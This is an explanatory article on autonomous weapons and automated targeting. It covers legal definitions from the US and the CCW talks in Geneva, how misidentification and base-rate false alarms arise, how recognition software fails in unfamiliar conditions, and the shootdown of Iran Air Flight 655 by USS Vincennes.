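# Autonomous Weapons, Automated Targeting and Misidentified Strikes

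## Autonomous weapons, automated targeting and the steps of a strike

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Targeting support software only finds, ranks or recommends targets, and a person approves the attack. Armed forces use both, along with automatic weapons that are much older than modern artificial intelligence (AI).

Attackers sometimes misidentify what they strike. On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a passenger aircraft that had just left Tehran. On 28 February 2026 a missile struck a school in Minab, Iran. To work out what part automation played in such a strike, and whether a person could have stopped it, an investigator has to know which steps machines carried out and which ones people did.

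### One strike, step by step

In a typical strike the attacker detects an object, tracks it, identifies it, decides whether to attack, fires, and assesses the result. Soldiers often call this sequence a kill chain. In a battery of surface-to-air missiles guarding an air base, for example, machines can take part in every step.

The battery's radar sends out pulses and receives echoes, and software separates the echo of an aircraft from those of hills, rain and birds. People can also report what they see or pass on warnings from other units, but no operator could sort raw echoes as fast as a computer.

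Software then joins successive echoes into a track, a continuing record of one detected object's position, course and speed. Operators can correct the track, for instance when two aircraft fly close together and the software merges them. Such software was already in use in the late 1950s, when the United States began directing its continental air defence with a computer network called SAGE. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2021), SAGE automatically generated tracks from many radars and showed operators which defences were within range. The operators then ordered those defences to fire. In later years SAGE could also send updates directly to the firing units, with no person in between.

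Identification means deciding what the object is. The battery can send an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio question that a cooperating aircraft answers automatically. A correct answer identifies the aircraft as friendly. An object that does not answer could be, for example, an enemy, a civilian aircraft without the military code, or a friend with broken equipment. Software can also compare the object's speed, height and radar signature with stored profiles and suggest a label. A person can check that label against information the radar does not provide, such as a nearby airport's flight schedule or a neighbouring unit's report by telephone.

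The next step is deciding whether to fire. Software is good at calculating how soon each track will reach the base, which launcher has the best chance of a hit, and which threat to deal with first. In an automatic mode, it can also launch without anyone's approval if the track meets criteria that people set beforehand. An operator can ask a superior for permission, wait for another radar sweep, or hold fire because some detail does not fit.

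Either an operator or the software can give the launch command. The missile then steers by its own sensor or by guidance signals from the ground. An operator can abort the attack in flight with some weapons, but with others nobody can intervene after launch.

Assessment is the last step. The radar can show whether the track has disappeared, and if it has not, software can recommend or launch a second missile. A vanished track is evidence that the missile hit the object, but people usually have to look at wreckage, photographs or reports from the ground to learn what the object was.

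An attack on a building follows the same steps at a different pace. Analysts may find the site in a satellite image months before the strike, in which case the "track" is a database entry. Targeting support software is used between detection and recommendation.

### How three institutions define an autonomous weapon

A weapon is autonomous if it selects and attacks targets without a person choosing the particular thing it hits. Other automated functions, such as a missile steering itself or a drone landing on autopilot, do not make a weapon autonomous. A weapon can be autonomous even if a person switched it on, since somebody activates every weapon.

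The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the January 2023 directive kept the 2012 definition but removed the word "human" before "operator". The directive also has a category of semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* therefore places the boundary between the two categories at the judgement about targets,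 and adds that it is unclear how the Department interprets "specific target groups".

States took longer to agree on a common description. They discuss these weapons in Geneva under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group adopted a characterisation by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, who was addressing delegates at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), the December 2025 version in the group's series of drafts, describes the weapon as a combination of arms and technology that, functioning together, "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator".

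Unlike the American wording, this one has a third verb, "identify". An earlier draft, quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, had only "select and engage", and delegations argued at length over the addition. A weapon must meet the condition set by each verb, so an extra verb could exclude some weapons. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair addressed this concern by adding a subparagraph under which a weapon is not excluded from the characterisation merely because a human operator set the parameters of its targets.

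The other feature is the emphasis on capability. Shortly before the adoption, the chair stated the group's understanding for the record, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. He said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole paragraph, and that neither the system's purpose nor its primary function counts. The group had considered proposals to use such criteria and had not adopted them. Just Security reads the American definition somewhat differently, as covering a system that is both able and authorised to select and engage targets on its own. If a commander has forbidden the use of a gun's automatic mode, the gun would still meet the Geneva characterisation but, on that reading, not the American definition.

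The word "lethal" has less effect than its place in the title suggests. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, most states wanted to remove it, but a few, including China, Israel, Russia and the United States, insisted on keeping it. The compromise in the December 2025 draft kept the word but added that a system still counts when its user uses it only to injure people or damage objects.

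In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, endorsed the July 2026 draft of the Geneva characterisation as "workable and principled". The ICRC's own draft clauses start from what sets the weapon off. It proposes to ban systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", along with systems whose target profile, the set of sensor readings that a weapon treats as a target, represents persons. This wording has the advantage of describing a physical process, which avoids the question of whether a machine "chooses" anything. It also points to a practical consequence noted by the Turkish news outlet Anews, that the operator of such a weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where.

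### Six systems tested against the definition

A remotely piloted drone would become an autonomous weapon if its owner installed software that picked the target and released the missile. As long as its pilot does both, it is not an autonomous weapon, no matter how much of the flying its autopilot does.

A cruise missile on its way to fixed coordinates does not qualify either. It may fly for an hour without contact with anyone and correct its own route, but people chose its destination before launch and it cannot select another. If the coordinates are wrong or out of date, the error comes from the people and databases that supplied them.

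The automatic gun on a warship counts as an autonomous weapon. Its radar finds incoming missiles, its computer picks the most urgent one, and in automatic mode the gun fires without waiting for approval. It still counts if an operator watches and can stop it, since the American definition includes supervised systems and the Geneva one depends only on what the system can do. Armed forces have long treated such guns as acceptable within limits. An older version of the US Department of Defense directive allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for operators to handle themselves, but forbade the weapons to select humans as targets. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision also waived senior review for supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, again only if they target equipment.

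A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that waits over an area and then dives on a target. It counts as an autonomous weapon if it seeks radars by itself. Its crew chooses a search area and a type of signal, and the munition circles until its receiver picks up a match. It then attacks the source, a radar that nobody on the crew selected. The chair's statement in Geneva covers almost exactly this case. Under it, a system still fits the characterisation of an autonomous weapon when people supply a category or class and the system determines which objects within it to engage.

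The answer would be different if the crew had located one particular radar and sent the munition to destroy it. The Geneva text has an exception for a target, or a "specific group of targets", that the attacking personnel have determined, and the chair gave the example of a particular formation that they had identified. Several delegations distrusted this exception. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the last session, Ireland called it a loophole, because the operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates and the further it travels. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", to make clear that a human had determined each one. South Korea thought "specific" was redundant before "targets". The chair's explanation addresses much of Bangladesh's concern but not Ireland's, because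 a formation that the crew identified an hour ago may since have dispersed, and other vehicles may have taken its place.

Naval mines are hard to classify. A crew lays a mine and leaves, and a passing ship sets it off weeks or years later. An influence mine qualifies as an autonomous weapon because it compares the ship's noise or magnetic field with a stored profile and explodes if they match. A contact mine explodes against any hull that touches it. The ICRC's trigger language, applied to ships, clearly includes the contact mine. Its status under the Geneva wording is doubtful, because it identifies nothing and selects a target only in the sense that it destroys whatever arrives. The contact mine is best treated as the lower limit of the definition, since, as with every autonomous weapon, nobody decides on the individual attack.

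Software that only recommends targets is targeting support software, not an autonomous weapon, because it cannot attack, and a person must turn its output into an order. This classification formally applies even if the person approves each recommendation within seconds and without looking at the evidence. It therefore shows who formally made the decision, but little about how much thought went into it.

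None of these answers depended on AI. The influence mine and the radar-seeking munition need only simple electronics, so a weapon can be autonomous without AI. A program that ranks targets may use the latest machine-learning methods and still leave the attack to a person. Nigeria made the same point in the Geneva debate when it praised the characterisation as technologically neutral. AI still matters because, depending on its design and use, it can make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain, a point Anews draws from United Nations material.

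### A person in, on or out of the loop

Discussions of human control often describe a system's cycle of sensing, deciding and acting as a loop. With a person in the loop, the system waits for approval before each attack. With a person on the loop, the system attacks by its own criteria unless the supervisor stops it. With the person out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation.

These positions describe how a crew is using a system at a given moment. The warship's gun can pass through all of them in one afternoon. In manual mode, it displays a target and fires only when the operator presses a button. When the captain expects a missile attack, the crew switches it to automatic, and an operator supervises, ready to stop it. If that operator leaves the console or has too little time to react, the person is out of the loop, even though the gun is still in the same mode.

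A missile's speed alone can leave a supervisor little time to use a veto. If the radar first detects a missile six kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second, it will hit in 20 seconds. The gun must fire before then, so the supervisor has less than 20 seconds to notice the track, doubt it and stop the gun. The existence of a veto does not settle whether so little time allows meaningful human control, which is control by a person with the information, time and authority to judge an attack and stop it.

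A lost radio link has a similar effect on uncrewed weapons, but designers decide in advance how the weapon will respond. The older US directive required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform not select and engage targets after losing communications unless an authorised operator had already selected them. A designer could instead build a drone that continues without an operator.

Anyone investigating a strike therefore needs to know the mode the weapon was in, the state of the communications and how much time the operator had, as well as the weapon's model. These details seldom come out quickly, and Anews notes that public information does not always show how far people were involved in a particular attack.

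### Three legal rules for any attack

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to all the systems described above, autonomous or not. Three of its rules come up in nearly every dispute over a mistaken strike.

- Distinction: attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
- Proportionality: attackers must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
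- Precautions in attack: attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and to limit harm to civilians.

The rules bind people, who must apply them to the facts at the time of the strike, but those facts can change after a person has made the choice. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers borrow for transport and then return to ordinary service. The bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers. An hour later the law protects it again, but it looks the same to a sensor. This risk is much lower for tanks and warships, which are military by nature, so the ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons to targets of that kind.

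## What misidentification is and why accurate systems still produce it

Misidentification means taking an object or person for something it is not, and attacking because of that belief. It can happen even when the weapon works perfectly. If a crew mistakes a bus for a missile launcher and aims at it, a more accurate missile is more likely to destroy the bus.

Other kinds of strike can leave wreckage similar to that of a misidentified strike. A missile can miss its aim point, for example because its guidance failed, even if the attacker was right about the target. An attacker may also correctly identify a military target and accept that the attack will probably hurt civilians nearby, or deliberately attack people it knows are civilians. Wreckage shows where the weapon landed, but investigators usually need the attacker's records or testimony to learn where the crew aimed and what it believed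 was there.

Some errors closely resemble misidentification. Suppose fighters use the ground floor of a building while a family hides in the basement. An attacker who bombs it has identified the building correctly but failed to detect the civilians. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) treats that failure as a separate kind of error. If the building had held only the family and the attacker had mistaken it for a headquarters, the strike would have been a misidentification.

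Misidentifying a target also undermines the judgement of proportionality. The attacker makes this judgement before the attack, as Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* explains. An attacker who has mistaken a family for fighters counts them as targets rather than bystanders, so the estimate of bystanders can be zero for an attack that kills only civilians.

### Precision does not correct a wrong identity

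Analysts at CNA, an American research organisation (not CNAS), have studied about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm. In about half of the incidents in Afghanistan, the supposed military target was itself civilian, according to *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022). US forces there had assumed that civilians died because they were near a genuine military target. Measures to protect bystanders could not have prevented the attacks in which the target was civilian. In examples from CNA (2018), US forces mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons, and a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant.

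Misidentification accounts for a much lower share of cases in other records. Hathaway and Khan, a law professor and an investigative reporter, examined more than 1,300 US military assessments of reported civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. They cite a New York Times analysis that found misidentification in only 4% of the cases the military accepted as credible, but found that it was a major factor in 17% of incidents at the sites its reporters visited. The wars and counting methods differ too much for a single rate. But the gap between 4% and 17% suggests that an attacker's own files undercount misidentification, because a force that still believes it hit fighters won't record an error.

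Better weapons do little to prevent misidentification. In August 2021 a US drone crew struck a car in Kabul, believing that the driver was an Islamic State operative carrying explosives. The driver was an aid worker, and the strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

More accurate missiles don't correct mistakes in identifying targets. If a crew identifies its targets correctly 80% of the time and its missiles reach the aim point 90% of the time, 72% of its shots hit a correctly identified target and 18% hit a misidentified one. Perfect missiles would raise those shares to 80% and 20%.

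CNA's *Drone Strikes in Pakistan* reports that drone engagements in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011 were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than engagements by crewed aircraft, despite the drones' advantages. It attributes the difference to weaknesses elsewhere in the targeting process. The figure covers every cause of civilian casualties, not only misidentification.

### Where the error arises

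A wrong identity can enter at several points between the sensor and the decision to fire, and an imaginary example helps with each.

A sensor can give a bad reading. For example, heavy rain can weaken the echo from an airliner so much that the object looks the size of a missile on radar. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds images of the ground from many echoes. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists further problems with these images: speckle (grainy noise), layover (a distortion that shifts the tops of tall objects) and occlusion (something blocking the view).

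An accurate sensor reading can still mislead if it is interpreted in the wrong frame of reference. For example, a crew might park its radar vehicle facing east while the display is set as if the vehicle faced north. An airliner to the east would then appear to the north, where the crew expects an attack. A misaligned launcher caused this kind of error before Flight 752 was shot down.

Software or people can confuse two tracks. For example, when a fighter and an airliner cross paths, the fighter's "hostile" label can end up on the airliner. Lewis and Ilachinski call it misassociation when someone attaches information about a real target to civilians. In one incident during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a pilot linked a threat report to the wrong location and caused casualties among civilians and friendly forces there.

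The classification can be wrong even when the reading and the track are sound. For example, image software can label a farmer's water tanker as a military fuel truck. Voss (2025), in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, describes the same difficulty for human analysts, who may have to decide from a poor image whether a vehicle supports missiles or is a large civilian van.

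A record can be out of date. For example, a database might still list a warehouse as an ammunition store although the army left two years ago and a furniture company moved in. Voss, an intelligence officer in the US Air Force Reserve, warns that a photograph captures one moment and that analysts may need to verify it again. An outdated target record also figures in the strike on the school in Minab.

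The last type is a wrong inference about intent. A driver speeds towards a checkpoint because his wife is in labour, and soldiers conclude that he is a bomber. They are right about the car, its speed and its direction, but sensors cannot measure why he is hurrying. Before the Kabul strike, US personnel saw signs of a plot in the careful loading of a package, a stop at a Taliban checkpoint and the closing of a gate.

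Hathaway and Khan describe a similar inference before a 2015 strike on two homes in Mosul that killed four civilians. Men had opened and closed a gate for arriving cars, and in its report the military took this as a sign of controlled access to an Islamic State facility. Nobody had seen weapons, but the military reasoned that the group usually hid them. On that assumption, the failure to see weapons could not count against the conclusion.

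### Why most alarms can be false

Even a system with low error rates can give mostly false alarms if real targets are rare. Suppose a battery's software follows 1,000 tracks, of which 5 are hostile, and flags 95% of the hostile tracks and 2% of the harmless ones. On average it flags 4.75 hostile tracks (95% of 5) and 19.9 harmless ones (2% of 995), so about 19% of its 24.65 alarms are right.

The same software labels about 98% of all tracks correctly, because nearly all of them are harmless and it leaves most of those alone. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as 98% accurate, while four out of five of its alarms would be false. The general formula is:

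share of alarms that are right = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of tracks that are hostile (the base rate), d is the share of hostile tracks that the system flags, and f is the share of harmless tracks that it flags. If half of the tracks were hostile, about 98% of the same system's alarms would be right.

People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm by the system's accuracy and forget p. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* gives an extreme example from counter-terrorism, where programs search phone records and social networks for signs of plots. The security expert Bruce Schneier estimated that such a search could produce tens of millions of false alarms for every real threat.

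A second check can remove most false alarms if its errors are independent of the first check's. Suppose it has the same error rates and examines only the flagged tracks. It confirms about 4.51 of the 4.75 hostile tracks and about 0.40 of the 19.9 harmless ones, so about 92% of the confirmed alarms are right. However, the system misses a few more attacks, because the two checks together catch about 90% of hostile tracks instead of 95%.

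If the second check reads the same faulty data, as when two operators look at one misaligned display, it gives the same answers and the figure stays at 19%. Even a small overlap makes the second check much less useful. If a shared fault causes one in ten of the false alarms, and the second check always passes those, only about 66% of the confirmed alarms are right. An investigator therefore needs to know where each check got its information, as well as how many checks there were. Experiments are needed to measure how often people catch a machine's errors in practice.

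New evidence can also fail as an independent check when operators interpret it in light of what they already believe. Hathaway and Khan describe a US search for an explosives factory north of Raqqa, Syria, in November 2016. Operators saw white bags in a walled compound and took them for ammonium nitrate, an ingredient of explosives. They struck a truck leaving the compound, saw what looked like secondary explosions, and treated these as confirmation. The force then received approval to strike three buildings. A later review found no ammonium nitrate and no secondary explosions. The compound was more likely a cotton gin, and the blast had reflected off a nearby building.

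### The firing threshold

Recognition software usually produces a score for each track or image, and someone must set the threshold score that triggers an alarm or a launch. A lower threshold catches more attackers but also flags more harmless objects. The table applies three invented thresholds to the same 1,000 tracks.

| Threshold | Hostile tracks flagged | Harmless tracks flagged | Missed attacks | False positives | Share of alarms that are right |
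|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.2% | 1 | about 2 | 67% |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 0.25 | about 20 | 19% |
| Low | 99% | 10% | 0.05 | about 100 | 5% |

The best row depends on how bad each error is, which can't be determined mathematically. If a commander considers a missed attack four times as bad as firing at a harmless object, firing at anything more than 20% likely to be hostile minimizes expected harm. If the commander considers shooting down an airliner nine times as bad as missing an attack, the threshold rises to 90%.

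High alert makes a crew more likely to fire because a missed attack seems worse, there is less time for another check, and the crew expects more hostile tracks. Suppose a warning leads the crew to expect 50 hostile tracks among the 1,000 instead of 5. With the middle setting, the crew would then consider an alarm about 71% likely to be right. That estimate is correct if the warning is, but if there are still only 5 hostile tracks, the true likelihood remains 19%.

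Shootings at US checkpoints and convoys in Iraq show how a low threshold for firing can harm civilians. Soldiers fired at vehicles and people that seemed threatening, and the US military recorded more than 500 cases of civilian harm from such incidents in the first half of 2005. Lewis and Ilachinski name misidentification as one risk factor, and another was a tendency to fire from much further away than self-defence required. Firing early protects soldiers from a bomber, but they have to decide before the driver has had time to slow down or they have had a good look at him. Civilian harm fell significantly after US forces changed their tactics in mid-2005, so not all of the earlier harm was necessary to keep soldiers safe.

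The same detection threshold can have different effects as conditions change. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) assumes that a detector's response to its threshold depends on current conditions, and proposes a way to estimate that response from a single image. A threshold could therefore produce more false positives in haze than in clear weather.

### Recognition systems in unfamiliar conditions

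Developers measure a system's error rates on test data, which may differ from what its sensors later record. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several such shifts. One is label shift, in which each class of object looks the same as before but becomes more or less common, with the effect that the base-rate calculation describes. The radar dataset *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), for instance, is balanced across 40 types of civilian vehicle. A commander cannot tell from a good score on balanced data how many alarms will be right where one track in 200 is hostile.

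The appearance of objects and their surroundings can also change. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a neural network on ATRNet-STAR images from two simple landscapes, sandstone and bare soil. The network correctly identified the vehicle in 96.8% of new images from the same landscapes, but in only 22.8% of images from factory, urban and woodland scenes.

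Shaya traced part of the failure to the background by blanking out either the vehicle or its surroundings. With the vehicle removed, the network still scored 75.6% in the familiar landscapes, so it had learned to associate types of vehicle with the ground around them. In the new scenes, it scored 6.9% from the background alone. Showing the network only the vehicle raised its score there from 22.8% to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the errors, but most of the drop in its score had other causes. A model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did not solve the problem.

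Accuracy also depends on the angle from which the radar looks down. It averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Vehicle types did worse when they lacked training images that other types had. At a 45-degree gap, accuracy was 22.4% if no type had training images from the test angle. If most types had them and a few did not, accuracy for those few was 9.0%, and the network labeled most of their images as better-covered types. A military system with many images of enemy trucks and few of local civilian ones could fail in the same way, although Shaya's angle tests used only civilian vehicles and did not measure how well the network separates military from civilian ones.

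In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, trained a detector on 360 ordinary photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. They scored it by mean average precision, which combines correct labelling with accurate location and has a maximum of 100. The score fell from 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones. The vehicles were mostly easy to see, and the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. When the team used an image generator to add camouflage to some of the training pictures, the score on camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9. The camouflaged test set had only 303 pictures from the web, mostly close-ups taken from the ground, so the result may not carry over to a drone at altitude.

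*RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), which reports a related TNO experiment, did use drone images. The infrared detector only had to find vehicles, not identify their type. It scored 63.3 mAP on familiar datasets, 50.8 on a new one that resembled them, and 25.6 on another that drones had filmed from much lower down. Adding real infrared images from the new settings to the training data raised the last two scores to 67.5 and 52.3, more than any of the artificial images did, but an armed force may have no real images of a new setting before it deploys.

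Choosing a bigger or higher-scoring model does not reliably solve the problem. *SULAND v2*, a 2026 benchmark of landmine detectors, found that detectors ranked differently on familiar and unfamiliar data, and that larger versions did not consistently hold up better on unfamiliar data. Training data for military targets is also hard to collect. An older article, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, reported that one US Air Force algorithm's true success rate was closer to 25%, and noted that pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles are much harder to obtain than pictures of pedestrians.

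Operators also cannot count on the software to show when its performance has dropped. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) examined methods that estimate a radar detector's performance from its own output, without correct answers to check against. A common family of these methods tended to overestimate performance when conditions had shifted. The paper proposes a correction that compares the output with the mix of classes in the training data. Without such a correction, a crew in unfamiliar conditions could trust the detector too much when its alarms had become less reliable.

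## Automated air defence and the aircraft it has mistaken for threats

Air-defence crews usually fire at targets they cannot see. The target may be 50 kilometres away, in darkness or above cloud, and appears on their screen as a symbol with a few numbers beside it. The crew has minutes at most, and sometimes seconds, to identify it. Several crews have got it wrong and shot down airliners or aircraft from their own side.

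### From radar return to launch

Once software has joined radar echoes into a track, it gives the track a number, and the crew or the software adds a provisional label such as "friendly", "unknown" or "hostile". The label often comes from a standing rule. US ships in the Persian Gulf in 1988 had instructions to label all tracks from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Under such a rule, the crew presumes an airliner is an enemy until it has evidence otherwise.

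To find that evidence, the crew can send an IFF query and compare the track with airline timetables and civil flight corridors. It can also watch how the object moves. An airliner that has just taken off climbs steadily and keeps to its course, while an attacker may descend, speed up or turn towards the unit. Some units can detect the radar that a fighter uses to find its target, and many can call an aircraft by radio.

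Most of these clues are weak on their own. Eighteen civil airways crossed the Gulf in 1988 and covered at least half of its navigable waters, so an aircraft could easily be inside one by chance. Iranian military aircraft sometimes flew along them. The American investigators concluded that only visual identification, for example by a fighter pilot, could positively distinguish a civil aircraft from a hostile one. US forces in the Gulf did not have enough aircraft to do this around the clock.

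Software or people then rank the tracks, largely by how soon each could strike. An airliner whose route passes over the unit scores as a high threat on this measure because it is flying straight toward the crew.

The unit then asks a higher commander for permission to fire, and the commander can approve the engagement, forbid it or attach conditions. Rules of engagement, the orders that specify when a force may fire, usually let a unit defend itself without waiting for approval. A commander at a distant headquarters may know only what the unit has reported, in which case approval adds no independent check. If the commander approves, the crew assigns a launcher, points a guidance radar at the target if the missile needs one, and fires.

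### What an IFF reply proves

IFF equipment works in several modes, some of them exclusively military. Civil air traffic controllers use the mode that American forces in 1988 called Mode III. When a radar queries a civil transponder in this mode, the transponder sends a four-digit code assigned by a controller, and usually the aircraft's altitude. The code is not secret, and military aircraft can send one too. An encrypted military mode requires a key that changes regularly, so a correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. Airliners don't have the key, so they cannot give that reply.

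Silence is much weaker evidence, because a friendly aircraft's equipment may be broken. Iranian fighters that threatened US forces on 18 April 1988 did not answer in any mode, but at other times Iranian military aircraft answered in several modes, including the civil one. Suppose a battery sees 200 friendly flights for every enemy aircraft, and the equipment fails on one friendly flight in 100. Even if every enemy is silent, two out of three silent aircraft will be friendly.

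In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former US Air Force fighter pilot said a fighter crew should query an unidentified aircraft and, if no friendly reply comes, go and look at it. The pilot said flying without a transponder was "not a basis to engage", because the aircraft would also have to show hostile intent. A missile battery on the ground cannot go and look at an aircraft, so it depends more on other clues.

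### Automatic modes and the time available

Like a warship's gun, a missile battery can have a manual and an automatic mode. The modes differ only in whether an operator or the system launches the missile. Even in manual mode, software may have classified the track, ranked it and suggested a launcher before the operator fires.

The argument for automatic mode is that a crew may have too little time to decide for itself. Suppose radar detects a missile 45 kilometres away, approaching at 900 metres per second. The crew wants to destroy it at least 9 kilometres from the base, and its interceptor takes 10 seconds to fly that far. The missile will be 9 kilometres away after 40 seconds, so the crew must launch within 30. If the radar had detected an airliner flying at 200 metres per second, the crew would have 170 seconds, enough for a second IFF query and perhaps a call to the airport. But a crew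 that has already mistaken the airliner for a missile, or for a fighter about to release one, will not use the extra time.

Air-defence forces also describe a battery as "autonomous" when it has lost, or never had, its connection to headquarters and neighbouring units. This sense of the word is unrelated to autonomous weapons, and the battery's crew may still launch every missile by hand.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

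In 1988 Iran and Iraq were at war, and US warships were escorting tankers through the Gulf. After an Iraqi attack hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake in May 1987, the United States made clear to its captains that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. Shortly before July 1988, Iran moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that military and civil aircraft shared. American commanders warned their ships of a possible attack around the 4 July holiday.

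On the morning of 3 July, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a long-range radar to computers that can track many objects at once. At 10:17 local time, 27 minutes late, Iran Air Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai with about 290 people aboard. The radar detected it 47 nautical miles away. The ship was near the middle of the airway, so the airliner was flying almost straight at it.

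The crew member in charge of identification checked the airline timetable but did not match the track to the late flight. He also sent an IFF query, and his set showed code 1100 in Mode II, a military mode. US intelligence associated that code with Iranian F-14s, so he reported a possible F-14 over the ship's internal circuit. The airliner had sent only a civil code, 6760 in Mode III.

The false reply probably came from the airport. The operator's set displayed replies from one area at a time, and he had to move that area by hand. US Department of Defense investigators found that he had left it near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The weather that day trapped radio waves close to the sea, making them travel further than usual, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered his query. The investigators could not confirm which aircraft it was.

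Another crew member soon tagged the track as an F-14 on the ship's large display. The captain's air-warfare adviser told the regional commander that an F-14 was approaching and that the ship intended to fire at 20 miles unless it turned away. The commander had no usable live data link, so he could not check the identification himself. He agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. One officer on the Vincennes jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge it.

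The ship sent repeated warnings on the military and international distress frequencies, but nobody answered. Some of the military warnings addressed an "Iranian F-14". The investigators thought the airliner's pilots were probably not listening to the international frequency, because they were busy with the climb and had to talk to two control centres. They also called the warnings ambiguous, since a pilot could not easily tell which aircraft the ship meant.

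Rogers did not fire at 20 miles, partly because the ship had detected no radar emissions from a fighter. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, a crew member began reporting over the circuit that it was descending, and kept repeating this as it came closer. Rogers fired when it was about 10 miles away. Two missiles destroyed the aircraft and killed everyone aboard. He had known of the track for about four minutes and had less than one minute to make the final decision.

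The crew's reports and the data from the ship's own computers describe two different aircraft.

| | Crew's reports | Recorded data |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Military code linked to Iranian F-14s | Civil code only |
| Altitude at launch | About 7,800 feet, descending | 12,950 feet, climbing |
| Speed at launch | About 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Path | Veering off its route to attack | Inside its airway throughout |

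The investigators asked medical experts how trained people could misread a simple number. The experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously distorts data that contradict it. The investigators also thought the crew member might have confused range with altitude, or read out ranges that others heard as altitudes. The figure of 7,800 feet was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when it was falling towards the sea.

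The adviser had the correct altitude on a console directly in front of him, but he passed the false report to Rogers without checking it. The large screen that both men used for the overall picture did not show altitude. The investigators recommended that the navy add altitude to the screen and find a way to make the IFF set follow a selected track automatically.

The recorded flight path is strong evidence. Analysts found the ship's data tapes excellent, and crew members on the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, also remembered a civil code and a rising altitude. But the tapes did not record what Rogers and his adviser did at their consoles, and the investigators did not have the aircraft's flight recorder. The finding that nobody was culpable deserves more caution because it came from the armed force that had fired.

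Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that they probably did not change the outcome. He said that without the F-14 report the track would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". The investigating officer, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's computers.

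Crowe's argument excuses the crew but not the procedure, because if he was right, an airliner on a normal climb had almost no way to show it was harmless once the crew had labelled it an assumed enemy. But the evidence could be read differently. Two crew members on the Sides thought the aircraft was a pilgrimage flight, and their captain judged it no threat to his own ship, although he was not directly in its path and had less reason to fear it.

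Crowe's first public account repeated the crew's mistakes. He said the aircraft was diving, flying at more than 500 miles per hour and outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. After the inquiry, the Pentagon planned to modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, but it disciplined nobody, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

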